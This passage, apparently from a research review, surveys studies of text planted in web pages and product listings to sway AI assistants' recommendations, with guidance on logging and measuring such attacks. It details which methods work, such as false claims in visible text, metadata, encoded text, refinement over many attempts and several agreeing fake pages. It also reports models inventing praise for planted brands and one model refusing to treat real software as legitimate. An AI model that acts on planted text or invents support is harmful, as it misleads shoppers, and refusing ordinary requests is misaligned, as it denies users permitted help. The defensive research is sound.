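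In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product listings to measure how much planted text's effect depends on retrieval. Their system retrieves ten listings, has a language model re-rank them, and passes five to the same model, which recommends three. They added planted text to the listing in tenth place and counted how often the model recommended that product. In one version the altered listing always reached the re-ranker, while in the other they re-indexed the catalogue and the listing reached the re-ranker only if the system retrieved it again.

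| Planted text | Listing still retrieved | Recommended when retrieval was guaranteed | Recommended in the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed directive | 51–68% | 41–46% | 12–18% |
| Text that a model refined over several attempts (three methods) | 87–99% | 45–59% | 40–59% |
| Strings found by numerical optimisation (three methods) | 67–80% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–2.5% |

The ranges cover keyword and embedding retrieval. The directive did badly because it was unrelated to the shopper's query and made an otherwise relevant listing match the query less closely. When a listing with the directive reached the final model, it was still recommended 69% to 77% of the time, so the model offered little protection. The refined text stayed close to the query, and one of the three methods even did better in the full system.

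Yin and colleagues rightly say that the optimised strings mostly fail before they reach the model. The re-ranker rarely put them in the top five. Retrieval was not the cause, since the strings scored 2.5% or less even when retrieval was guaranteed.

The re-ranker was a poor filter against the other kinds of planted text. In a separate comparison, adding a re-ranker raised the average success of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points, and shortening its list to five items reversed only 4.6 points of that increase. A re-ranker built on a language model also processes the planted text and can be manipulated by it. These results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and from listings without customer ratings or sales figures, which are harder to fake.

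In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 factual questions with ten Google results each and gradually added fluent AI-written pages containing false facts. When these pages made up between half and two-thirds of the pool, the keyword-based ranker BM25 gave them 19% to 24% of the top ten places. A language model used as the ranker gave them less than 0.1%.

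The 19–24% is the share of retrieved places that bad pages took, not the share of bad pages that were retrieved. It is well below their share of the pool, so keyword ranking also kept many of them out. The answers hardly ever cited the bad pages that were retrieved.

The two studies are compatible because their planted texts differ. The false pages in Yu and colleagues' test began as clickbait written for search engines and, unlike the most successful text in Yin and colleagues' test, were not then refined by trying them out on a model. In a second test, AI-written pages that combined material from real search results took about 80% of the top places under both methods when they made up two-thirds of the pool. A model can thus be good at rejecting weak pages and still favour well-written ones from an interested party, which limits re-ranking as a defence.

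### What to log

An operator who keeps only the final answers cannot tell at which step planted text got through. These records make that possible:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The user's question, each search derived from it, and the time | Finding the search that brought a page in |
| The address, score and place of every candidate, including those just below the cut | Seeing which page a newcomer displaced |
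| Each candidate's place after re-ranking, and whether it went to the model | Telling a retrieval problem from a re-ranking problem |
| The exact text the model received, in order | Fixed replay: running the model again on the same documents in the same order, with only the suspect text changed |
| The versions of the index, encoder, re-ranker, model and prompt | Ruling out a system update as the cause of a change |
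| Who can write on each page | Finding editable pages that many answers depend on |

The log needs to contain the exact text, not just a link, because a forum reply can disappear and a snippet may contain only a small part of the page. Questions and résumés contain personal information, so the operator also needs to restrict access to the log and set a date for deleting it.

An operator can use the questions and the addresses of the retrieved pages to calculate how often each page recurs, as an attacker would, and then check which of the recurring pages outsiders can edit. For example, a forum thread that turns up in half of all kettle searches is worth checking regularly for new replies.

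Operators who buy search as a service may not be able to keep all of this. Caville and colleagues compared the main providers' tools in September 2026 and found that Anthropic's fetch tool returns the text it extracts from a page, while OpenAI's web search and Google's URL Context do not. Operators using those two can save the links and download the pages separately, preferably right away, but the copies may not match what the model read.

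## Measuring how far planted text moves a ranking

An operator who has saved the exact pages behind an answer can test how a suspect passage affected it. Asking an assistant about kettles before and after publishing the text is simpler, but a difference between the two answers proves little, because AI recommendations vary a good deal even when nobody has planted anything.

### How much answers vary on their own

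Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 product questions three times each, usually about two hours apart. They measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both answers divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five kettles with three in common have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43.

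| System | Overlap in products | Overlap in websites shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gemini | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| AI Overviews | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The product figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Other measurements are higher. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated questions to four assistants within 24 hours and found average brand overlaps of 0.33 to 0.48. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites 0.50 to 0.61 for same-day repeats.

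The marketing research firm SparkToro measured how often the lists were identical, which is a much stricter standard. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a less than one in 100 chance that ChatGPT or Google will give the same list of brands twice.

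Repeating a question within a day doesn't avoid the variation in cited sources. Schulte and colleagues found that the sources cited in two answers overlapped about as little within a day (0.32 to 0.43) as from one day to the next (0.34 to 0.42). Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the AI systems, not from changes on the web.

If the Venlow enters the list of recommendations the day after somebody plants a forum reply, a single live comparison can't show whether the cause was the reply, a different set of retrieved pages, or chance.

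### Fixed replay

In fixed replay, the tester saves the retrieved set E and changes only the tested text to make E′. The tester then gives the model each version with the same question, settings and document order. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers comes from the altered text.

To build SIREN, Caville and colleagues saved the pages behind a recommendation and returned them to the model as search results, not as part of the user's message. They made each new edit to a clean copy of the pages so that edits could not accumulate.

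The wording of the question also has to stay fixed. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), the overlap between answers was only about 0.13 when versions of a question differed in added details such as a place. Some of that difference is appropriate, since a more specific question should get a different answer, but a difference that large would hide the effect of a planted sentence.

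Models favour some positions in a list, so the result of a test can depend on the order of the documents. Keeping the original order shows what the planted text did in a particular answer. To measure the text's strength more generally, *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put each product list into ten random orders, used the same ten before and after the edit, and took the median rank.

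Fixed replay leaves out the search and usually runs through a developer interface (API) instead of the consumer app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's app and API moments apart, and on average only 12% of the websites shown appeared in both.

### The target item

The choice of target affects the result because an item near the bottom of a ranking has more room to rise than one near the top. Caville and colleagues chose an item absent from the original answer where they could, and otherwise the lowest-ranked item with a suitable page to edit. This suits a test of whether an absent or low-ranked item can reach the top, but it exaggerates the average seller's prospects. Nimase and colleagues avoided the choice by using each of the 729 items in their lists as the target in turn.

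Testing with an invented product makes it easier to trace what moved a ranking, because the model can't have learned about the product in training. Luo and Chen replaced a real brand's name with an invented one and kept the rest of the page. But this also gives the invented brand the real brand's reviews and removes a competitor's mention from the page. The test measures the effect of the whole swap, which is a bigger change than a seller makes by adding a sentence about their own product.

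### Control runs

Control runs use the unmodified pages to measure how often the target ranks first without planted text. Caville and colleagues made 160 of these runs, and the target never ranked first. If the runs were independent and the target had a probability p of ranking first in each, the probability of it never doing so would be (1 − p)¹⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1.85%. The target's rate of ranking first without planted text is therefore probably below 2%.

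But the runs were not fully independent. There were 20 for each of eight combinations of question and model, and the target's place never changed within a combination. Treating the eight combinations as the sample gives (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, or p = 31%, so the controls can't rule out an untouched target sometimes reaching first place in up to 31% of new combinations. The true figure is probably much lower, partly because seven of the eight targets were chosen for being absent from the original answer.

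The controls also show that the wording of a model's output can vary without changing the ranking. One combination produced 16 different texts in 20 runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, but the target's position stayed the same.

Controls can also test the scoring method. Luo and Chen found no invented brands in 275 answers based on clean pages. When they gave the models no pages, their matching rule still flagged an invented brand in 5 of 1,680 answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

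### The changed text

Each run should change only one thing. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a guide for sellers, recommends keeping the query and the competitors the same, testing one type of added content at a time, and reporting the difference from the baseline instead of the absolute rate.

A useful extra control is a neutral edit of the same length in the same place. If a neutral sentence about the Venlow's cord raises the product's ranking as much as a claim that it is the quietest kettle, the rise comes from the extra mention rather than the praise.

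The evaluation script also has to stay the same for results to be comparable. Nimase and colleagues used two scripts to score the same promotional texts, which were generated by StealthRank, a published attack program. The average normalised rank gain, a measure explained below, was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script and 0.05 with the one used for the rest of GEO-Bench. The scripts differed in prompt format, product list, query wording and how they handled product order, and the researchers did not isolate which difference mattered. Gains from different papers are therefore a poor basis for deciding which attack is strongest.

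### Reading a rank from an answer

Software must convert each written answer into a number, and small scoring rules can affect the result. Luo and Chen search for the invented brand's name only in the final answer, so they don't count cases where the model considers the brand in its reasoning but rejects it. They also checked that mentions were recommendations. In 99% of the positive cases, the name was in the numbered list. They inspected the eight mentions most likely to be warnings, and all were favourable.

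Caville and colleagues used a language model to read ranks during their attacks, but for the published results they used fixed text-matching rules and a manual check. They counted 63 first places from the model's readings and confirmed 62 of them. Four of the 62 came from answers that gave the target as the top choice without a numbered list. Excluding those four would lower the success rate from 50% to 46.8%. The rules for what counts as a first place should be settled before the test, and the person checking should not know which answers come from altered pages. Caville and colleagues acknowledge that their check was not blinded in this way.

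### Fooled rate, rank gain and success at rank k

The fooled rate is the share of test cases in which the model recommends the planted item. Luo and Chen tested 12 models on 225 products with three altered pages each. The models recommended the invented brand in 1,154 of the 2,700 cases, a fooled rate of 42.7%. A recommendation in fifth place counts as much as one in first.

Rank gain is the number of places an item rises. Success at rank k is the share of cases in which it finishes in the top k. To compare lists of different lengths, researchers use normalised rank gain:

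(r₀ − r*) / (L − 1), clipped to between −1 and 1

Here r₀ is the baseline rank, r* the best rank after editing, and L the length of the list. An item missing from the list counts as rank L + 1. If the Venlow is missing from a list of five, it starts at rank 6:

| Place after the edit | Rank gain | Normalised rank gain | Success at 3 | Success at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still missing | 0 | 0 | No | No |
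| Fifth | 1 | 0.25 | No | No |
| Fourth | 2 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Third | 3 | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Second | 4 | 1 | Yes | No |
| First | 5 | 1 (1.25 before clipping) | Yes | Yes |

An item that starts out missing from the list gets the same score for reaching second place as for reaching first, although first place may be worth far more to the seller. This happens because a missing item can rise L places, while the formula divides by L − 1. Reporting success at rank 1 alongside the normalised gain distinguishes the two outcomes.

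Success at rank k has a different weakness, since it can count an item that was already in the top k before the edit. One of Caville and colleagues' targets started third in a list of three, so it counted as a success at rank 3 even if an edit did nothing. Success at rank 3 was 68.5% over all their trials, but a target moved into the top three from outside in only 50% of trials.

### Twenty attempts or one

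The "best rank" in the formula may be the best of many attempts. In each SIREN trial, an AI attacker wrote an edit, saw the resulting rank, and could revise the text until the target came first or the attacker had made 20 attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Trials that reached first place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 32.3% |
| 10 | 41.1% |
| 20 | 50.0% |

The 50% is the success rate of a search with 20 attempts, not of a typical edit. It is slightly inflated because about a quarter of the 124 trials used only kinds of text that had done well earlier. Without those trials, the success rate is 6.5% for one attempt and 43.5% for 20.

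Taking the best of 20 attempts also makes it more likely that an edit reaches first place by chance. If useless edits succeeded 1.85% of the time, the upper limit from the control runs, 31% of searches would still reach first place. Testing the winning text again in new runs guards against this. When Caville and colleagues ran each of the 62 winning edits ten more times, the target came first in 80.5% of runs, far too often for chance. Since half of the searches succeeded, an attacker who searches first and then uses the result once would reach first place about 40% of the time, provided the same pages are retrieved.

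The success rate after many attempts matters most for a kettle seller, who can test text on a public assistant, while the rate after one attempt is closer to the relevant figure for a job applicant, who can't test a draft. Testing only one attempt can also make a model look safer than it is. In the trials that covered every kind of text, Claude Sonnet 5 never put the target first after one attempt, but it did so within 20 attempts in 26% of trials.

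### How many repeats, and how many questions

Schulte and colleagues estimated how precisely repeated live questions measure the share of answers that name a brand. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true share, was 0.37 for one run and 0.081 for seven. They recommend at least seven runs, but acknowledge that the errors for larger numbers of runs are lower bounds, because they drew each sample from the same ten runs. With independent runs, the single-run error is divided by the square root of the number of runs, so seven runs would have an error of 0.37/√7, or about 0.14, and it would take 14 to bring the error below 0.10.

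Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), about ten runs before the text is planted and ten after are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 80% of answers. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes 80 to 90 runs in each condition.

Repeating one question improves the estimate for that question only. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) separates the randomness of the AI system from the error due to a limited sample. In an example with 200 queries about running gear, one website received 9.5% of citations (95% confidence interval 5.5–12.5%) and another received 6.0% (4.0–8.0%). A confidence interval for the difference between the two shares compares the sites more directly, since they could differ even though their separate intervals overlap.

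Fixed replay allows a paired comparison, which is more sensitive because each question serves as its own control. Suppose a tester runs 60 kettle questions with and without a planted claim:

| | Venlow listed without the claim | Venlow not listed without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed with the claim** | 8 | 12 |
| **Not listed with it** | 2 | 38 |

The 46 questions with the same result both times don't show the direction of the effect. If the claim had no effect, the other 14 should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen 1.3% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Luo and Chen use to compare the same model on the same products under two settings. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 6% and might miss the effect.

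Related cases remain dependent even with the pairing. The 729 targets in Nimase and colleagues' test came from only 83 lists, and targets in the same list share a question and competitors. The researchers therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole lists with replacement 5,000 times and measuring how much the average varied. In SIREN, the success rate was 50% over 124 trials but ranged from 26% to 100% across the eight combinations. The uncertainty for a new question is therefore much larger than the interval of about 41% to 59% that would come from treating the trials as independent.

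### Several manipulators at once

Most tests alter one item and leave the competing items unchanged. They measure the advantage of being the only manipulator, which may disappear when competitors also alter their items. A better test repeats the experiment with one altered item, then several, then all of them. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes the benchmark C-SEO Bench, which varies the number of altered items in this way.

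In a complete ranking without ties, the average rank gain over all items is always zero. The places of five kettles, for example, always add up to 15, so if one kettle moves up, others must move down by the same total. Researchers should therefore report the average change separately for items with and without planted text.

Even if all the gains cancel out, the shopper may still get a worse list, because the ranking now reflects skill at writing planted text rather than quietness. To detect this, a tester needs an independent measure of quality, such as laboratory noise readings for the kettles. SafeGEO, another benchmark described in *Humanity's Last Choice*, sets the products' attributes and usefulness in advance, so a tester can measure both how far the target rises and how good the recommendations remain.

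## Web pages that change which brands and businesses are recommended

Researchers have tested planted text on web pages since 2024. Early experiments used directives, but more recent ones rely mainly on claims, which work better on current models.

### Directives in 2024

For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories, such as shampoo and blenders. They gave a model all eight pages from a category in random order and asked it for a recommendation. The product mentioned first in the answer scored eight points, the next seven, and so on. They then added a directive to the start of the page for the product with the lowest average score in each category. Another model wrote the directive and revised it over several rounds.

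The directive raised the product's score by an average of 3.4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. The gain with Llama was 96% of the maximum possible. The products tested were the lowest-ranked ones, so they had the most room to rise. The directives written for GPT-4 Turbo also added 2.9 points with Sonar Large Online, a commercial model from the search company Perplexity. But the researchers gave Sonar the links, so the pages did not have to rank in a search.

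*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) tested live assistants, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The researchers put 50 pages about made-up products on their own website and asked Bing to choose between an invented camera and a real one from a brand such as Nikon. Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers when its page had no directive and in 59.4% when the page included one. The real camera stayed at 57.9%, since an answer could recommend both. An ordinary search would not have found these pages, so the researchers told Bing to look at their site, which a real shopper would not do. Microsoft added protections after they reported the problem in March 2024, so the figures describe an older version of Bing.

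Nestaas and colleagues also had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained a directive. They found that a seller without a directive could do better by adding one, however many competitors had already done so. But when all the sellers added directives, the assistants recommended their products less often than when none did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of answers that recommend the Ossel kettle and then the share that recommend the Venlow:

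| | Venlow's maker plants nothing | Venlow's maker plants a directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ossel's maker plants nothing** | 60%, 60% | 20%, 90% |
| **Ossel's maker plants a directive** | 90%, 20% | 40%, 40% |

Ossel's maker does better by planting a directive, whether Venlow's maker plants one (40% instead of 20%) or not (90% instead of 60%). The same is true for Venlow's maker. If both therefore plant one, each gets 40%, although each would have had 60% if neither had done so.

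Every seller can lose because an assistant, unlike a complete ranking, may leave out some or all of the products. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when it found several directives.

### Invented brands in real search results

Luo and Chen's benchmark FORGE, published in June 2026, covers 225 products and services in 15 categories, including phones, skincare and restaurants in Shenzhen. Each question is in Chinese and asks for five recommendations. For each question, Luo and Chen saved ten pages from a live search. The main test uses no directives. It replaces the main brand's name on each of the top three pages with the name of the same invented brand.

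All 12 models recommended invented brands:

| Model | Recommended the invented brand | Put it in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
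| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 73.8% | 53% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When models recommended the brand, they ranked it first in 57% of cases and in the top three in 84%.

A seller can't normally replace a competitor's name on other people's pages. Luo and Chen also tried two changes closer to what sellers do, using a third of the products. In one, they added a promotional paragraph to each of the top three pages, much as someone might add a forum reply. Models then recommended the invented brand in 25% of cases on average, compared with 38% for the same products when the researchers swapped names. In the other, they replaced the whole text of each page with a made-up review, similar to the paid articles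 in the Chinese trade, and the average rose to 78%.

The added paragraph may have had less effect because the real brand was still on the page, or because it mentioned the invented brand less often. The design can't separate these explanations. The averages also hide large differences between models. The added paragraph never worked on GPT-5.4, but it worked in 68% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than the name swap did.

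### One page or several

The title of Luo and Chen's paper says that one polluted page is enough. They tested this on the six open-weights models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and only with phones, home appliances and electronics accessories. They changed between one and ten of the ten pages, starting from the top:

| Pages changed | Lowest rate among the six models | Highest rate |
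|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 44% | 100% |

One changed page at rank 1 was enough in about a quarter of cases for GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral, but in only 2% for two of the Qwen models. The average for all six models was 13%. When the changed page was lower in the list, the average fell to between 1% and 4%, although individual models reached up to 13% at rank 3. Each model's percentages are based on 45 questions, so 2% is one case. Models were less vulnerable in these three categories than in the others, so one page might work more often in another category, such as restaurants.

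Other experiments found different effects of position. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues put a directive on one page to promote a news site described on another, and the directive worked best when it was on the last page Bing read. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed three fabricated pages at the top, middle or bottom of the search results given to Gemini 3 Flash and found no significant difference. The effect of position therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of text, and a planted page may do harm even when it isn't ranked first.

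Both recent tests did find that several pages have more effect than one. When Chen and colleagues planted one, two and three pages that appeared to come from independent sources, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases. Repeating one source two or three times made little difference. These results are a reason for operators to be wary of looking for agreement between websites, which is a natural check, because someone can create that agreement by posting on three sites.

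### What the model already knows about brands

In the main FORGE test, the average fooled rate was 81.7% for dining, about 60% for personal services and supplements, near 30% for home appliances and electronics accessories, and 22.8% for phones and PCs.

Luo and Chen attribute the difference to what models learned about brands in training. A model trained on a lot of text about Apple and Huawei can recommend them whatever the retrieved pages contain, but its training text probably included little about noodle shops in Shenzhen. To measure this, they asked the six open-weights models for five brands of each product without giving them any pages, then calculated how much the models' lists overlapped. The fooled rate was lower in categories with more overlap. The correlation over the 15 categories was −0.65, so overlap accounts for about 42% of the variation in the fooled rate between categories.

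This is a correlation, and agreement between models is only an indirect measure of knowledge. Another possible explanation is the number of brands in the retrieved pages. The 150 dining pages had 135 different main brands, while the 150 home-appliance pages had 74. If almost every page promotes a different restaurant, an invented restaurant on three pages may have more support than any real one. Luo and Chen's analysis partly supports this explanation. For the four models they examined, the number of brands in the pages predicted the fooled rate better than the agreement measures did.

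A smaller English version of the test also suggests that brand knowledge gives limited protection. The categories ranked in the same order, with rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. But the smartphone rate was almost twice as high as in the Chinese test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 20% in Chinese and 90% in English, although that model presumably learned at least as much about phones from English text. Each model had only ten questions per category, and the products differed from those in the Chinese test.

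To test the effect of brand names, Pfrommer and colleagues rewrote each manufacturer's page to describe another brand, then paired names and texts in different combinations. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking depended heavily on the name and very little on the text. Even so, a directive gave the model's lowest-ranked product 83% of the possible gain. Knowledge of brands may therefore make a model less responsive to ordinary product text without protecting it from directives.

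Even when Luo and Chen changed all ten pages, Qwen3.6-27B recommended the invented brand in only 44% of cases, so it must often have used brand names from its training. This reliance on familiar names protects well-known brands against invented ones, but it also puts honest new companies at a disadvantage. Such a model would be less likely to recommend the Venlow even if it really were the quietest kettle.

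### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This might be expected to help them notice a suspicious brand, but Luo and Chen found the opposite in both of the models they tested. They ran each model on all 225 products with reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Fooled only with reasoning | Fooled only without |
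|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 38.7% | 53 products | 12 products |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.4% | 71.6% | 29 products | 9 products |

The difference is too large to be due to chance in either model, but its size is uncertain. The same models also reasoned before answering in the main test, where they were fooled only 45.8% and 73.3% of the time. Against those rates, the effect of reasoning shrinks from 18 and 9 percentage points to about 7 and 2. Both are small open-weights models, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

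Longer reasoning sometimes accompanied a correct rejection. When one of the six open-weights models mentioned the invented brand but did not recommend it, its reasoning had a median length of 7,983 characters, compared with 1,360 when it did recommend the brand. Luo and Chen conclude that brief reasoning leads a model to accept the planted evidence, and that only sustained scrutiny leads it to reject that evidence. But the model determined how long it reasoned, and it may have written more because it had already found a reason for doubt. Forcing a model to reason for longer would therefore not necessarily help.

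The models also added praise that was not in the altered pages. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 called an invented brand "frequently recommended" in technical communities and mentioned successful drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the same brand as a frequent first choice in reviews and user forums. In general, answers that recommended an invented brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases of this kind as answers that did not.

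Models may invent praise for any brand they recommend, not only planted ones. In the same answer, Claude Opus 4.7 also praised a real screen protector for its reputation and sales on several platforms. A shopper could mistake the supposed forum discussions for independent support for a brand, when the model made them up.

### Twenty-three kinds of edit

FORGE tests whether a model will recommend a brand that does not exist, while Caville and colleagues' SIREN tests whether a real business can overtake real competitors. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for restaurants in a large city, wildlife tours, hotels in a European capital, and vegan pizza. For each question and model, they edited one of the 9 to 28 pages the model received.

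They tried 23 kinds of edit on the first two questions. Eight that had done well then went on to the hotel and pizza questions. In 62 of the 124 trials, the chosen business reached first place within the 20 attempts allowed. These results cover the 92 trials that used the full range of edits:

| Kind of edit | Trials | Reached first place | Average normalised rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in visible text | 12 | 83% | 0.958 |
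| Claims in metadata | 16 | 56% | 0.797 |
| Encoded claims in metadata | 16 | 50% | 0.594 |
| Encoded claims and directives elsewhere on the page | 16 | 38% | 0.500 |
| Claims and directives in link titles and image descriptions | 20 | 25% | 0.312 |
| Directives in visible text | 12 | 17% | 0.208 |

Metadata describes a page to software and does not appear on the screen. Encoded text looks like meaningless characters to a person, but a model may be able to decode it. Both worked, so a human reader could miss the planted text. However, the most effective edits were ordinary statements that any visitor could read, such as a ranked list or an answer in a page's frequently asked questions.

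A planted claim can seem more credible once it appears in an AI's answer, as one wildlife-tour trial with Sonnet 5 shows. The planted text was in link titles and image descriptions on the tour operator's own website. When the text contained only general praise, the operator received just an honourable mention. Later, after the text included made-up review figures, the operator rose to second place, and the answer attributed the figures to the operator's own marketing. Two attempts after that, the operator reached first place, and the answer stated the figures as fact without identifying the operator as their source.

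The winning edits worked more reliably on Haiku than on Sonnet. In new runs on the same pages, the business came first 93.6% of the time with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet. The overall figure, 80.5%, is closer to Haiku's because Haiku had more winning edits. When an edit failed on Sonnet, the business usually dropped out of the ranking.

Edits developed on one model also didn't always work on the other. Those developed on Haiku put the business first in only 18% to 22% of runs with Sonnet, while those developed on Sonnet for the pizza question worked every time on Haiku. Switching from Haiku to Sonnet would therefore disable many edits written for Haiku, but testing one model doesn't show that another is safe.

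### Why claims did better than directives

In SIREN's visible text, claims produced a gain of 0.958 and directives a gain of 0.208. Both were in the same part of the page and used the same kind of edit, so the difference is mainly due to what the text said. One of the three directives told the model not to recommend a competitor, which promotes the target indirectly, but leaving it out raises the directives' average only to 0.28. Claims also did better than directives in link titles and image descriptions (0.562 against 0.146) and in encoded versions of those (0.500 against 0.375).

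A likely reason is that a claim fits the task. A model asked for the best restaurant has to look for statements about which restaurants are good, so it can use a false ranking the same way as a true one. A directive is an instruction to do something other than weigh the evidence, and developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Sonnet 5 sometimes described the directives as embedded instructions and named the page that contained them.

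The difference between the two models supports this explanation. In visible text, directives produced a much smaller average gain with Sonnet (0.042) than with Haiku (0.375), while claims were almost as effective with Sonnet (0.917) as with Haiku (1.000). These averages come from only two questions per model, and each model had its own set of pages.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company. They hid either a directive or a claim in the same parts of a page's code. Gemini recommended the promoted product in one of 44 cases (2.3%) with the directive and eight of 44 (18.2%) with the claim. Most of the other 12 models ignored both.

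In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues had found directives to be the most effective kind of planted text in search assistants. Better training since then probably explains much of the change, though the tests also differ in other ways. Directives can still work on less resistant models. Once a listing containing a directive reached one Qwen3-8B system, the system recommended the product in about 70% of cases. With newer models, a filter that removes only directives would leave the more effective kind of planted text in place.

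### Do the results hold for other models?

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SearchGEO, is the closest of these experiments to an independent check on FORGE. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, legal services and consumer technology, and the models could run further searches before answering. They replaced the top result or the top three with fabricated pages promoting a named brand. Across all kinds of planted text, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

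This seems to contradict FORGE, where Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand about half the time. The language and the type of change explain part of the difference. The first two columns here average Luo and Chen's results for phones, skincare and restaurants, and the third gives Chen and colleagues' results for three fabricated pages that agree with each other:

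| Model | Names swapped, Chinese | Names swapped, English | Fabricated pages, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 87% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 47% | 0% |

In both tests, the Gemini models were more vulnerable in English than the other two. In FORGE's Chinese results, the four models rank in the reverse of SearchGEO's order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did relatively well when Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with made-up reviews, recommending the invented brand in 24% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. It may be better at recognizing fabricated pages than at noticing a false name on a real one. Neither benchmark's ranking is therefore a safe basis for choosing a model for another language or kind of planted text.

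Newer models were not consistently safer. With three fabricated pages that agreed, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the promoted product in 45.5% of cases, compared with 72.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages cited one another, the newer model recommended it more often than the older one, in 75.0% of cases compared with 65.9%. In a small side test about add-on programs for AI agents, GPT-5.5 recommended a made-up program in 16 of 18 cases. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 17, although it was fooled in only 0.8% of cases in the main test.

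Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the made-up programs, but partly because it also rejected real software. Even without planted pages in the search results, it gave no useful answer to any of ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. In eight of them, it refused to treat OpenClaw or its add-ons as legitimate options. Measuring only how often a model is fooled would miss this failure, so a test should also include questions whose correct answer is a real but unfamiliar product.

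FORGE, SIREN and the study by Chen and colleagues all assume that the search returns the planted page. The highest recommendation rate for a single page in FORGE was 27%. If a page about the Venlow kettle ranked first in one search out of ten, and the model recommended the kettle in 27% of those cases, the Venlow would appear in about 2.7% of answers because of that page.

Evidence from live assistants is consistent with web pages changing recommendations but can't prove that they do. In Tang and colleagues' study of Chinese paid articles, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of answers that didn't. But some of those pages were genuine coverage, and a well-known client is more likely to have such coverage and to be recommended anyway.

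SIREN covers only four questions and two models from one company. The planted claims could be false, and Caville and colleagues did not test whether true statements would work as well, so the results don't show how much an honest restaurant could gain by describing itself better.

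## Product listings and shopping agents

On a shopping site, the seller writes the product description that the site's assistant reads, so planted text usually reaches the model along with the product. Text planted on the open web reaches it only if a search returns it. A clumsy edit to the description can still make the listing match the shopper's query less well, as Yin and colleagues found with directives. The description is also the easiest part of a listing for the seller to change, because lowering the price costs money and buyers supply the ratings.

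### Optimised strings

Early experiments used text that made no sense to a human reader. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the model Llama 2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. They added a string of characters to one machine's listing, and a program repeatedly altered the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with that machine. The final string was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

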